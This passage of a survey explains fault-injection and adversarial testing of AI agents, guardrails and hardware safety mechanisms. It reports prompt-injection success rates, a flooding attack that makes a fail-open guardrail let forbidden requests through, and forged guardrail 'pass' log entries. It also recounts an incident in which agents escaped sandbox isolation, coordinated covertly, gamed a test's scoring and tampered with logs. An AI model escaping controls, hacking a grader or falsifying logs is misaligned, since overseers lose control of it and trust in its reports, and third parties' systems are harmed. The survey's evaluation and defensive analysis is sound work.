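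Most faults had little effect on the outcome. The main model, Qwen3.6-27B, carried out 71.4% of a set of smart-home commands correctly with faults and 75.6% without. In the most obvious failure, the model repeated one word or word fragment until it reached its length limit. Rubey and colleagues call this a token storm. It happened in 11.3% of the model's runs with faults on AgentDojo, a set of tasks that require several steps, and the agent never recovered. Across all three sets of tasks, the faults increased the amount of text the model produced by 38%, and runs with token storms accounted for 96% of the increase.

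Tool requests in the wrong format were about as common on AgentDojo, at 11.0%, but the agent still completed the task in 24.4% of those cases. It noticed that nothing had changed, or compared its request with the tool's instructions, and then sent a corrected request. Other faults left the agent's language fluent and its requests valid, but introduced a wrong number or an unjustified change to a payment. A format check would miss these errors.

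AgentDojo also tests prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a message, to make the agent act for the attacker. Another test, Agentic Misalignment, puts the agent in scenarios where it may choose a harmful action on its own. The table shows how often each happened. For prompt injection, it includes only pairs of runs in which the agent read the hidden instructions and completed the user's task.

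| Model | Behaviour | Without faults | With random faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Followed hidden instructions | 32.7% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Followed hidden instructions | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| Granite4.1-30B | Followed hidden instructions | 51.3% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Took a harmful action | 33.3% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Took a harmful action | 5.6% | 3.4% |
| Granite4.1-30B | Took a harmful action | 5.6% | 4.5% |

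On average, random faults hardly changed the agents' susceptibility to prompt injection. The figures for harmful actions moved in different directions, but they may come from as few as 18 runs per model, since the percentages without faults are all multiples of 1/18. If so, a different outcome in a single run would change a percentage by more than five points.

Rubey and colleagues then selected one random fault in Qwen3.6-27B that had led to a successful prompt injection, and repeated all the AgentDojo tests with that fault in place. The attacks succeeded in 43.0% of cases, compared with 31.0% without the fault. The 31.0% baseline differs from the 32.7% in the table because the repeated tests included all cases. In the tests that imitate the workplace messaging service Slack, the attack success rate rose from 57.0% to 92.0%.

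An average can easily hide a fault like this. If one fault in 50 raised the success rate by 12 points and the others had no effect, the average would rise by only 0.24 points. Faults that make an agent less susceptible, for example by confusing it, would make the rise even harder to detect.

The replay is still weak evidence for the size of the effect. It covers one fault, and Rubey and colleagues give no confidence interval. They call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from ordinary variation between runs. Chance could plausibly explain a 12-point rise with 100 cases in each condition, where the standard error of the difference would be about seven points, but would be an unlikely explanation with 600, where it would be under three. The larger rise in the Slack tests is harder to dismiss as chance, but the researchers highlighted it because it stood out.

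If the effect is real, it would be hard to notice in operation, because the agent completed 58.0% of its ordinary tasks with the fault and 56.0% without it. A monitor that tracks failed tasks would not have detected the fault.

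## How are AI agents and their guardrails tested with injected faults?

In the experiments by Rubey and colleagues, flipped bits in an agent's weights sometimes changed its behaviour while its tools and other software worked normally. But an agent also depends on tool calls and their results, messages exchanged with other agents, guardrails on its inputs and outputs, and a log of its actions. A fault in any of these can lead to a wrong action even when the model works correctly.

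Tests for such faults borrow from chaos engineering, the practice of deliberately causing failures in a running service to check that it keeps working. The practice grew out of programs that Netflix used to disrupt its own production systems. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) applied it to agents by putting a layer of code around the tools an agent can use. The layer usually passes on a tool's real result, but sometimes it returns an error or an altered result.

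Chaos engineers test live services with real users and real load, whereas Gupta tests agents in simulated shops, calendars and ticket systems and recommends the method only for testing before deployment. It is also harder to tell whether an agent has coped with a fault than whether a web service has, because a failing service usually returns an error, while an agent can turn a faulty result into a fluent wrong answer. Gupta therefore checks the final state of the simulated system, for instance whether it holds a confirmed booking in the right passenger's name.

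### Where testers can inject faults

| Place | A fault that happens by accident | A fault that an attacker selects |
|---|---|---|
| Model response | The answer breaks off halfway | Someone who controls the connection rewrites the answer |
| Tool result | A price is a week old | A web page contains text written to mislead the agent |
| Message between agents | A message gets lost | A forged message arrives in another agent's name |
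| Guardrail | The filter times out in a busy hour | Someone overloads the filter while sending a forbidden request |
| Log | A full disk loses the latest entries | Someone deletes the entries that would reveal an intrusion |

Tool results are a common target. Gupta injects faults there, as do Mazumder and Lia (2026) in *AgentCheck* and Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*. The latter two teams work with tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to other software, and can place the injector between the agent and the tool without modifying either.

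*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) interferes with messages between agents instead. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentChaosBench, a benchmark with faults in tools, model calls, guardrails and messages. None of the five studies corrupts the log.

| Study | How it selects faults | Size | What the results can support |
|---|---|---|---|
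| Gupta | At random, with probabilities set by hand | 1,280 runs | Average success under an assumed mix of faults |
| Iannillo and colleagues | At random, with probabilities taken from incident reports | 1,350 runs, 450 of them with faults | Average performance under the kinds of fault that people report |
| Mazumder and Lia | By hand | 120 scenarios for each of five agents | Whether an agent handles these scenarios, and whether a repair helps |
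| Zhang and colleagues | By a fixed plan: ten fault types in five applications | 250 runs with faults, 25 without | Whether the log of a run reveals what went wrong |
| Zhou and colleagues | By a fixed plan: every combination of task, model, workflow and fault | 15,882 faults that took effect | Average and worst results within the plan |

No adversary chooses the faults in any of these studies. AgentCheck includes attacks, but their text stays the same even when an agent resists them.

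### Random faults from an assumed or a measured mix

Gupta ran 20 tasks with two models and two ways of organising an agent. In the fault tests, each tool call had a 17.5% chance of failing. A quarter of the faults were timeouts, a quarter were refusals for sending too many requests, and the rest were incomplete, reformatted or stale results. Gupta did not base these proportions on measurements from a real service, so the average results apply to an invented environment.

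Some of the conclusions also rest on very few runs. According to Gupta, request limits did the most damage, because 93.75% of runs succeeded with them, compared with 96.25% under the full mix. Each figure covers 80 runs, so the difference is only two runs, 75 successes against 77. Agents with a simple loop of reasoning and acting recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while agents that also reflected on their failures recovered from 35 of 52. If both designs were equally good at recovering, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in eight.

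Iannillo and colleagues based their mix of faults on real trouble reports. They collected 57,240 discussions from 1,774 public projects that offer MCP tools and used a language model to sort them. About 14,800 described failures. In the mix, 91.3% of faults are permanent, meaning they recur on every call until someone repairs the tool. Most of these are plain error messages.

They then gave 25 tasks to agents built with three frameworks and two models. Another language model scored task completion, and the average fell from 8.08 out of 10 without faults to 3.23 with them. Yet 88% to 97% of the runs with faults, depending on the framework and model, finished without a crash or timeout. A watchdog that only looks for stopped agents would have missed most of the damage. The model with 120 billion weights kept no larger a share of its fault-free score than the one with 20 billion.

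Trouble reports cover only the faults people choose to write about, so they don't measure how often each fault occurs. Iannillo and colleagues expect them to overrepresent lasting faults, and only 9 of the 1,905 faults injected in the experiment were temporary or recurring. The results therefore provide little evidence about short disturbances, which a simple retry can fix. The scoring is also imperfect. One agent converted units from memory instead of calling its tool and still received 9.3 out of 10 for completion.

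The study explicitly excludes intelligent attackers. Its mix of injected faults never includes a tool result written to mislead, so the scores can't be used to set a limit on how often such an attack would succeed.

### Stale data and misleading text

Mazumder and Lia test both kinds of tool fault with the same method. They record an agent's run with working tools, then repeat it with one tool response changed. The other responses come from the recording until the agent starts to act differently. A developer can then add a repair and repeat the test with the same fault.

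Five agents passed 95 of 200 runs in which a tool returned stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. They passed 184 of 200 runs with attacks, including all 50 in which a tool result contained hidden instructions. The higher pass rate under attack may not mean that agents resist attackers better than they cope with faulty data.

But the 50 passes come from only ten scenarios, each tried on five agents. Even if those ten were a random sample of all such attacks, an agent that passed them all could still fail up to 26% of the time, at 95% confidence. Real attackers don't choose their attacks at random. Unlike a fault such as a stale record, they can adapt to the agent by rewording a text that fails and trying again.

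Twenty of the attack scenarios in Mazumder and Lia's test come from MCPTox, a benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions. They report that attacks in MCPTox succeeded 72.8% of the time against the most susceptible agent. In their own test, every agent passed at least nine of the ten scenarios with poisoned descriptions. Differences in the agents and pass rules may explain much of the gap, but the gap still shows that a high score on a few fixed attacks is weak evidence about other agents and attacks.

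In one stale-data scenario, a user asks for India's current population and the tool returns the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion, labelled with its year. Three of the five agents presented this figure as current, while the other two gave a 2024 figure of about 1.43 billion. An attacker who wanted agents to use the old figure would also change the year, removing the clue that those two agents relied on.

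The two kinds of fault also need different repairs. On the weakest agent, repeating a failed call raised the pass rate for timeouts from 3 of 10 to 10 of 10. The pass rate for stale data stayed at 3 or 4 of 10 with every repair Mazumder and Lia tried, because an outdated database usually returns the same answer when called again.

### Lost messages and a second route

Zhou and colleagues ran 100 tasks with three models and three arrangements of cooperating agents. They injected faults by dropping, delaying, shortening or corrupting messages, or by replacing them with old ones. Of the 15,882 runs in which a fault took effect, 80.2% failed, although some of these would have failed without the fault.

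The 80.2% figure averages over very different systems. In two of the arrangements, the evidence for the final decision travels by a single route, and about 97% of the runs with faults failed. The third arrangement also sends the evidence directly to the agent that makes the decision, and only 47% of its runs with faults failed.

The second route helps because it carries a copy made before the injector touches the message. In follow-up tests, Zhou and colleagues found that evidence recovery failed when the same fault reached every available route. A voter that compares redundant channels has the same problem when those channels share a part. A second route protects against one lost message, but an attacker who controls the agent that produces the evidence can corrupt both copies.

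With a fixed plan, testers can also find where a fault does the most damage. On a set of website administration tasks, one model with a single-route arrangement succeeded in 90.7% of runs after losing a request to the working agent, and in 72.2% after losing an observation. It never succeeded after losing the final handover of evidence, so an attacker who could block only one message would choose that one. After an earlier loss, the agents could often look the information up again, but by the final handover they had stopped using their tools.

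Among the 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate warning. The share was 76.2% when the message arrived in a valid format but with parts missing.

### What one failure count can hide

*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell whether an agent that wrongly reports success ignored evidence of the failure or never saw any. For example, an airline's booking tool might report that it has changed a reservation when it hasn't, and the agent then tells the customer that the flight has changed.

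They define an injected fault as a change that makes a tool convey a false claim while the authoritative record supports a different one. An agent "adopts" the fault if it treats the false claim, or something derived from it, as true in a message, a tool call or a handover to another agent. Using the claim only to check it doesn't count. An observation is valid counterevidence if it meets five conditions:

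- Its source has at least as much authority on the matter as the faulty result.
- It concerns the same object, such as the same reservation.
- It concerns the same state or request as the false claim.
- The fault has not altered the source to agree with the false claim.
- Together with what the agent already knows about the task and tools, it is enough to contradict the claim.

He and colleagues selected 120 cases by a fixed rule, 30 for each of four faults. The faults were an earlier return date, a switched payment type, a wrong product option and a change that the tool reported but did not make. They accepted a case only if an agent could find evidence against the false claim through normal use of its tools before first using that claim. Each agent also had to solve the task without a fault first. Five models then produced 1,191 runs with injected faults in a simulated shop and a simulated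 airline.

For the unmade change, the main analysis covers 141 runs, one for each case that an agent qualified for and completed.

| When the agent saw counterevidence | Runs | Runs in which it adopted the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Before first using the claim | 57 | 17 |
| Only afterwards | 27 | 27 |
| Never | 57 | 57 |
| All runs | 141 | 101 |

The agent saw counterevidence at some point in 44 of the 101 runs that adopted the fault, but in only 17 did it see the counterevidence before first using the false claim. The overall adoption rate of 72% measures how often the false claim spread. The rate at which agents disregarded evidence they had already seen is 30%, based only on the 57 runs in the first row.

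The difference is largest for individual models. DeepSeek-v4-pro adopted the fault in all 30 runs but never saw counterevidence, so its 100% adoption rate doesn't measure how it would handle a contradiction. GPT-5.6-luna saw the unchanged reservation in time in all 29 runs and adopted the fault once. He and colleagues caution against reading these comparisons as causal, since an agent that checks early may also be more careful in other ways.

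A small change in the interface can also affect how often agents adopt a fault. In a separate comparison of 115 matched pairs of runs, He and colleagues kept the fault the same but removed a cue that prompted agents to read the reservation again. The number of runs with timely counterevidence fell from 54 to zero, and the number in which agents adopted the fault rose from 76 to 115.

A failure count supports a claim about how a system behaves under some condition only for the runs in which that condition occurred. In the experiment by Iannillo and colleagues, no fault occurred in 12.2% of the runs scheduled for one, partly because some agents made no tool calls. When these runs are excluded, the drop in the completion score is 67% instead of 60%.

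Recovery also depends on when counterevidence arrives. By the end of the run, the agent had dropped the false claim in 26 of the 27 runs where counterevidence arrived late, but still maintained it in 14 of the 17 where counterevidence had arrived in time. Even when the agent withdraws a claim, a customer may already have acted on it.

SSCBench includes only faults that an agent could have discovered, but an attacker would prefer undiscoverable ones. In another check, He and colleagues made the authoritative record agree with the false claim that a change had been made. The number of runs in which the agent adopted that change rose from 47 to all 56. An attacker who controls both the confirmation and the record could do the same, and checking the record would then falsely reassure the agent.

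### Guardrails that time out or wave a request through

If a guardrail doesn't finish examining a request within the time limit, the surrounding software must either let the request through (fail open) or block it (fail closed). A tester can find out which happens by injecting a single timeout. That test doesn't show how often the guardrail will fail when it matters, because this depends on whether someone is causing the delay.

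Suppose a system fails open, meaning it lets requests through when its guardrail times out. Under ordinary load, the guardrail times out on one request in 1,000, and one request in 10,000 asks for something forbidden. If the two are independent, both happen on one request in ten million. An attacker can make them coincide by flooding the guardrail and sending a forbidden request at the same time. If half of all requests time out during the flood, the forbidden request has a 50% chance of getting through, 500 times the ordinary rate. After ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is 99.9%.

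If an attacker floods a guardrail with requests, a system that fails closed would block the forbidden request, but it would also block legitimate users. That may be acceptable for a chatbot but dangerous for an agent that has to shut down a machine. A load test with ordinary traffic isn't enough to assess the risk in either case. The tester also needs to know how much load an attacker can generate and whether the guardrail shares computing capacity with services that outsiders can reach.

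Zhang and colleagues inject a different guardrail fault by overriding the guardrail's decision so that it records "pass" for a request it should have blocked. They then remove all traces of the injection from the log and test whether language models can identify the fault from it. Given three guesses, none of the five models identified this fault in more than 1 of 25 cases. When the fault was a tool returning an error, each model identified it in at least 23 of 25 cases.

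A forged "pass" looks the same in the log as a genuine one, much as a forged "I am alive" message looks genuine to a watchdog. A reader can detect the forgery only by judging independently whether the policy forbids the request. Comparing the log with one from a fault-free run did not help. Across all ten fault types, the best model's first guess was right 24.8% of the time, compared with about 9% for random guessing. These figures measure how well models diagnose faults afterwards, not whether the agents withstand them, and they come from logs that no attacker had edited.

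### When the AI system itself defeats a safeguard

The benchmarks above place every fault in the agent's surroundings, but agents can also defeat safeguards themselves. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several of its models did so in July 2026 while working on a task in internal cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. They got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

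Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says there were about 1,200 agents, each in its own isolated environment. The agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, including by tampering with logs.

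Fortune (2026) reported in July that OpenAI said the models had been trying to solve the test and had no malicious intent. OpenAI later concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) as of security, according to CyberScoop's news report *OpenAI*.

This kind of fault fits poorly into the taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues, which attributes faults to nature or to people. The agents themselves chose actions that served a goal and used what they learned from one attempt in the next, so the actions were neither random nor chosen by an outsider. For a tester, that makes the AI system an adaptive attacker, whether or not it intends harm.

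A random campaign can show that isolation survives a crashed server or a lost network connection, but it does not search for a way around isolation that is working normally, as such an attacker would. Testing one agent for a short time is also not enough. If each agent had a 0.1% chance per day of finding a way out, a tester who watched one agent for a day would almost certainly see nothing. With 1,200 independent agents, the chance that at least one would succeed on the first day is about 70%. If the agents can communicate, one success may let all of them out.

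OpenAI reports that the models, though in separate environments, exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure and communicated through unauthorised channels. The separation should have kept one agent's misbehaviour from affecting the others, just as separate channels protect a voter. Testing each environment on its own would not have examined the infrastructure they shared.

OpenAI also claims in its technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. Even if that is true of the agents' actions in July, it doesn't show that the guardrails would have stopped the agents. The agents might have acted differently with those guardrails in place, particularly since they had already tried to tamper with logs.

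Independent evidence on the incident is also limited. OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). But CyberScoop reported that the behaviour behind the breach had emerged more than two months earlier.

Among the agent benchmarks, the closest test is AgentCheck's set of ten scenarios in which a tool denies the agent permission. An agent passes if it reports the refusal and does not look for a way around it. The five agents that Mazumder and Lia tested passed 44 of 50 runs. But each scenario is a short task for a single agent, whereas the agents at OpenAI had days and could learn from one another. A closer test would give the AI system a goal that the safeguard obstructs and enough time to learn from its failed attempts. Such a test would amount to an attack campaign by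 the AI system.

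## What does it show when a mechanism survives an attack campaign?

A tester can establish that a safety mechanism has a weakness by defeating it once and showing how. If the tester fails, what that shows depends on who tried, what they knew, what equipment they had and when they stopped.

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) describes this asymmetry in general terms. Observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure, because security is a claim about what will not happen in the future. A system that has run for years without trouble may be sound, or it may have a flaw that nobody has found yet. Herley used a six-character lowercase password at a large online shop for 15 years without incident, which neither proves the password safe nor refutes the claim that an attacker will eventually guess it.

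A failed campaign also doesn't show that the mechanism stopped the attack. The testers may have used a faulty coil, or some other protection may have blocked them. According to Herley, no observation can refute a claim that a protection is necessary for security, so people add protections in response to new attacks and never find grounds to remove them. In a laboratory, testers can partly avoid this problem by switching the mechanism off and repeating the same attacks. If the attacks still fail, the campaign provides no evidence about the mechanism.

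### Why failed attempts give no failure probability

A tester who sees no failures in n random injections can put an upper bound of about 3/n on the share of dangerous faults. This rule does not apply to an attack campaign, because it requires future attempts to come from the same distribution as past ones, and the next attacker will choose different attempts. So 3,000 failed attempts do not show that the next attacker has at most a 0.1% chance per attempt. The count is also arbitrary, since a tester who fires the same harmless pulse 3,000 times gets the same n as one who tries 3,000 different pulses.

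Counting teams instead of attempts looks more promising, but the result may not hold for future attackers. Suppose 20 teams each attack a chip for a month and all fail. If they were a random sample from some population of teams, the tester could say with 95% confidence that at most 14% of that population would succeed in a month. In practice, the teams will have read the same papers and bought similar equipment, and an attacker who starts in three years will know more than any of them. Attackers also share what they learn, so even if only one team in 100 can find an attack, the other 99 can use it once that team publishes instructions.

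### Stating effort instead of probability

Security evaluators avoid the problem by estimating how much effort the easiest successful attack takes. Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, calls this effort the attack potential. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sets out a points system for it in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft published before the European Commission had adopted it.

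The evaluator scores two phases separately. In the identification phase, an attacker works out the attack and demonstrates it once. In the exploitation phase, someone else repeats it on another device using written instructions from the first phase. ENISA describes sharing these instructions as a worst case, since rival criminals might keep a profitable attack to themselves.

Suppose an attacker uses electromagnetic pulses to open a chip's locked debugging interface, as Wiersma and Pareja did with certified car chips. The times below come from their study, the other entries are assumptions, and the points come from ENISA's tables.

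| Factor | Identification | Points | Exploitation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Two weeks | 3 | Less than an hour | 0 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public | 0 | Public | 0 |
| Access to the target | Fewer than 10 chips | 0 | Fewer than 10 chips | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
| Total | | 11 | | 6 |

The attack scores 17 points. ENISA gives a product no rating if the easiest successful attack scores 15 or less. A product is rated resistant to attackers with "basic" potential if that score is at least 16. The higher ratings are "enhanced-basic" from 21 points, "moderate" from 25 and "high" from 31. The chip in the example gets the "basic" rating if nobody finds an easier attack.

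GlobalPlatform's *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025), a guide to evaluating chips for connected devices, uses the same point values to decide whether a product passes. A device has to resist every attack of up to 15 points for Level 2, 20 for Level 3 and 24 for Level 4. It fails if one attack within the range succeeds, even if it resists harder ones. The chip in the example could therefore pass at Level 2 even though the evaluators know how to break it, but the same attack would make it fail at Level 3.

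If an attack works only some of the time, GlobalPlatform tells evaluators to use the time needed for a 50% chance of success. With a 0.34% success rate and one attempt every 3.6 seconds, this is about 12 minutes, which adds no points for time in the exploitation phase. A mechanism that stops 99.66% of attempts may therefore add nothing to the score unless it also limits how often an attacker can try.

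The value of a delay also depends on what the attacker is after. ENISA gives the example of a card whose keys stop working a few days after the owner reports it lost. An attack that needs a week to extract those keys is useless. If the card holds a key that the whole system shares, an attack may be worthwhile even if it takes a year.

When an attack combines several techniques, the evaluator has to score the combination as a whole. Two steps of two days each take less than a week together, so adding their separate scores would overstate the effort. This matters for defences that require an attacker to inject several faults, because each extra fault may add few points or none.

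### What a laboratory can test in three months

ENISA expects testing a new chip to take about three person-months. Attackers may have years, so laboratories compensate for some of the difference with better access. A developer can give them special samples that run any test software or have some protections switched off, which makes weak spots much easier to find. The evaluator then estimates the attacker's effort twice, once without such a sample and once with one, adding points for the difficulty of getting it. The lower total usually counts.

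GlobalPlatform assumes that the attacker already runs their own program in the less protected part of the chip, and it awards no points for getting that far. Like intrusion injection, this lets evaluators test the inner protection without first breaking the outer one.

The requirement is to resist all attacks within a range, but a laboratory can observe only the attacks it tries. GlobalPlatform describes its own list of attacks as examples and lets laboratories concentrate on those most likely to succeed. A certificate is therefore evidence that skilled testers looked for attacks up to a certain level of effort and found none. There may still be an attack that takes little effort but that they didn't think of.

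### Feasibility ratings for cars

ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, uses a related scale called attack feasibility, which runs from very low to high and is lower for attacks that take more effort. One of the standard's rating methods considers time, expertise, knowledge and equipment, much as the smart-card guidance does. The method's fifth factor is the "window of opportunity", meaning how easily and for how long an attacker can get at the target.

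The smart-card guidance replaces this factor with the number of samples, because it assumes attackers can obtain cards and study them for as long as they like. The choice of factor can matter a lot for a car, because an hour alone with someone else's engine control unit is hard to arrange, but anyone can buy the same unit second-hand and work on it at home.

The two ratings also serve different purposes. Car makers estimate feasibility while they design a vehicle, often before there is anything to attack, and combine the estimate with the severity of the possible harm to decide which risks to reduce. A car maker's rating of "low" may therefore not be based on any testing, whereas a smart-card laboratory normally carries out at least part of an attack before it estimates the effort for the rest.

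### Ratings depend on judgement and go out of date

The obvious objection to effort ratings is that they look more exact than they are. If the evaluator in the example decided that a proficient person could have worked out the attack, the total would drop from 17 to 14 and the chip would lose its rating. Under ENISA's guidance, the developer can challenge the evaluator's figures, and the certification body decides if the two can't agree. Because the score is settled by discussion, it isn't a measurement in the way that a coverage figure is.

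The scores also become outdated as tools get cheaper. ENISA's price guide classes equipment as standard up to €10,000 and as specialised from €10,000 to €200,000. It lists electromagnetic pulse workstations as specialised, but *Automotive Hardware Attacks* puts the cost of equipment for such attacks at a few hundred dollars. If a cheap pulse generator is good enough, it would count as standard, and the example's score would drop four points to 13, which is low enough to fail Level 2 even though the chip has not changed.

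Evaluators know about this problem. GlobalPlatform says equipment will inevitably become cheaper and more common. The evaluation laboratory CESTI LETI warns in its slides that the state of the art moves extremely quickly and that powerful attacks are not necessarily costly.

An advantage of the ratings is that evaluators can date and repeat them. If a report lists the points for each factor, a later reader can change the entry for equipment and recalculate the total, which is impossible with a bare "passed". Experts also revise the tables. Common Criteria's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2013) was version 2.9 of the guidance, and ENISA's 2025 document builds on version 3.2.1. Shared tables don't remove judgement, but they let readers see where two laboratories disagree. However, a new total only updates the rating of known attacks. Evaluators have to test the product again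 to find out whether it resists attacks discovered since.

### Testers who know the defence

Even extensive testing shows little if it uses the wrong attacks. Designers usually build a defence against known attacks, so repeating those attacks mainly confirms that the defence works as intended. A real attacker will study the defence and look for what it doesn't cover. For example, an attacker who knows that a program checks a password twice will try injecting two faults.

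In adaptive testing, testers learn how the defence works and adapt their attacks to it. They assume that the attacker also knows the design, a principle that goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. Designs leak, and attackers can buy many products and take them apart, so a defence that depends on a secret design may fail without warning.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 recent defences for language models. Some were meant to stop users from obtaining harmful answers, and others to stop prompt injection. Developers typically test such defences with a fixed collection of attacks, or with weak automated searches not tailored to the defence. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and spent considerable resources on them. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although developers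 had originally reported success rates near zero for the majority of the 12.

The original figures may well have been accurate for the attacks tested, but they were little evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker who adapts to it.

Nasr and colleagues did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. A defence that fails against well-funded experts might still keep out people with less time or skill, and a rating of the effort needed to break it could show this. But the developer would have to claim only that level of protection, and the near-zero attack success rates suggested much stronger protection.

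### Trying every fault

For some fault models, testers can try every fault instead of sampling or searching. The one-second program's memory grid is far too large for this, but a program that executes 10,000 instructions has only 10,000 possible single-instruction skips. If none of these skips defeats a safety mechanism, the mechanism can withstand any single skip, whether random or chosen by an attacker, at least for that program and input.

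Hoffmann, Schellenberg and Paar (2021), in *ARMORY*, built a simulator that injects faults into programs for a family of small processors common in connected devices. They used 24 fault models, including skipped instructions, flipped bits in instructions and changed values in processor registers. One of their two test programs starts a device and runs its main software only if a checksum matches the expected value. The other encrypts data, and certain wrong results help an attacker work out the key. Trying every fault, one at a time, took between half a second and 22 seconds for each version of the unprotected programs on a computer with 56 processor cores.

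Hoffmann and colleagues then added two well-known defences. The first repeats each instruction, or splits it into equivalent steps, so that skipping one has no effect. Other researchers had already formally proved that this protects against any single skip, and once it was added, no single skip was exploitable any more. The second defence checks that the parts of the program run in the right order, and it caught most illegal jumps.

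Counting exploitable faults across all 24 models gave a different result. The table shows the totals for two versions of the start-up program, compiled from the same source code with different settings.

| Defence | Optimised for speed | Optimised for size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 8 |
| Repeated instructions | 111 | 233 |
| Order check | 5 | 4 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

Nearly all the additional faults were single flipped bits in an instruction, which can change where a jump lands. In some cases the program landed in the middle of a long instruction whose second half was itself a valid instruction. It then continued past the check and ran the unauthorised software. The longer program has more places where this can happen, but length alone doesn't explain the increase. In the version optimised for size, repeating instructions roughly tripled the number of executed instructions but multiplied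 exploitable faults by 29.

In the encryption program, the total rose with every combination of the two defences. Hoffmann and colleagues stress that the defences were never meant to protect data, so this isn't a flaw in them. But a developer who tested only for skipped instructions would have reported a perfect result for a program that had become easier to attack in other ways.

Small changes can also invalidate an exhaustive result. Moving unchanged code to a different place in memory added ten exploitable faults to one version of the start-up program. The result therefore applies only to the exact program file tested, and testers have to repeat the simulation whenever someone recompiles the program.

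### Limits of exhaustive and formal checks

The number of combinations grows quickly once an attacker can inject more than one fault. A program that executes 10,000 instructions has about 50 million pairs of skips. Hoffmann and colleagues needed 8 to 24 hours to simulate pairs of faults in the unprotected start-up program, even after leaving out the fault models that change single bits. The protected versions were too large to check in a reasonable time.

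The search found attacks that a person would probably have missed. In one, the first fault skipped the calculation of the checksum, which left a row of zeros in its place. That fault would have achieved nothing alone, but the second made the program compare the zeros with a part of memory that also held zeros, so the check passed. In many other pairs of faults, only one needed precise timing. Some defences insert random delays on the assumption that an attacker has to time every fault precisely, and these results cast doubt on that assumption.

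A simulator can also leave out things that real chips do. ARMORY follows the processor's published specification and stops wherever the specification doesn't define what happens. Hoffmann and colleagues measured how one real chip behaves in some of these cases and added this behavior to the simulator. ARMORY then found up to 39 more exploitable faults in 12 of the 16 versions of the encryption program. The first simulation had covered every fault in its models but missed some of their consequences.

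Formal verification can cover all inputs as well as all faults. One method, model checking, translates a program into a mathematical model and examines every state the program can reach. Given-Wilson and colleagues explain that this can prove a property absolutely, but that real machine code has an enormous number of states. Earlier work, they note, therefore limited how far the checker looked. They instead used statistical model checking, which examines a sample of possible runs. It can handle larger programs but, like a random campaign, may miss rare problems.

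Even a complete proof depends on its fault model. Given-Wilson and colleagues fired electromagnetic pulses at a real chip, and no single model matched the effects, so a proof about skipped instructions would not rule out a successful pulse. Herley points out that when a proof wrongly assumes an attacker can't do something, observing a successful attack reveals the mistake. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) argues that security claims should improve in this way, through counterexamples. If a mechanism comes with a proof for single skipped instructions, testers can leave those faults out of an attack campaign and spend their time on ones the proof doesn't cover.

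## Can a safety mechanism tell an attack from a breakdown?

A tester knows whether a fault was random or deliberately chosen because the tester injected it, but a safety mechanism in operation detects only the resulting error. A flipped bit looks the same whether a particle, a worn memory chip or an attacker flipped it, but the best response may depend on the cause.

### Responses that work against each other

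The usual responses to a breakdown are to retry, restart or switch to a spare, which all rely on the disturbance having passed or affecting only one part. In an attack, a retry gives the attacker another attempt, and a spare with the same software and keys gives them another copy of the same target. A restart may also erase traces of the attack from working memory. Wiersma and Pareja advised against trusting an error even when the chip has recovered from it. Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*, warn that operators who mistake an attack for a fault often respond ineffectively and leave the system more vulnerable.

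The usual responses to an attack are to lock the device, cut it off from the network and preserve evidence. *SECREDAS* (2023), a project on automated vehicles, describes a car that detects manipulated camera images, warns others by radio and deletes the certificates that authenticate its messages. Nearby vehicles and roadside equipment can then stop relying on it. If a dirty lens triggered this response, a car that nobody attacked would lose its connection to the others.

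An attacker who can't break into a device may be content to make it lock itself. In a machine that has to keep running, such as a ventilator, a lockout could do more harm than a break-in.

### Five signals, and how each can mislead

| Signal | Why it suggests an attack | A breakdown that looks similar | How an attacker can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed authentication | The sender lacks the right key | A replacement part has the wrong key | Take over a sender that has the key |
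| Errors close together in time | Independent random faults rarely cluster | A chip or connector is failing | Space out the attempts |
| Errors in critical functions | An attacker chooses what to damage | A broken data line corrupts the same bit of every number | Cause harmless errors elsewhere too |
| Errors in several separate parts | Separate parts rarely fail together | The parts share a power supply or a bad software update | Attack one part at a time |
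| Alarm from a voltage or light sensor | Some attacks disturb the supply or open the chip's package | A weak battery causes voltage dips | Use a method that the sensor does not detect |

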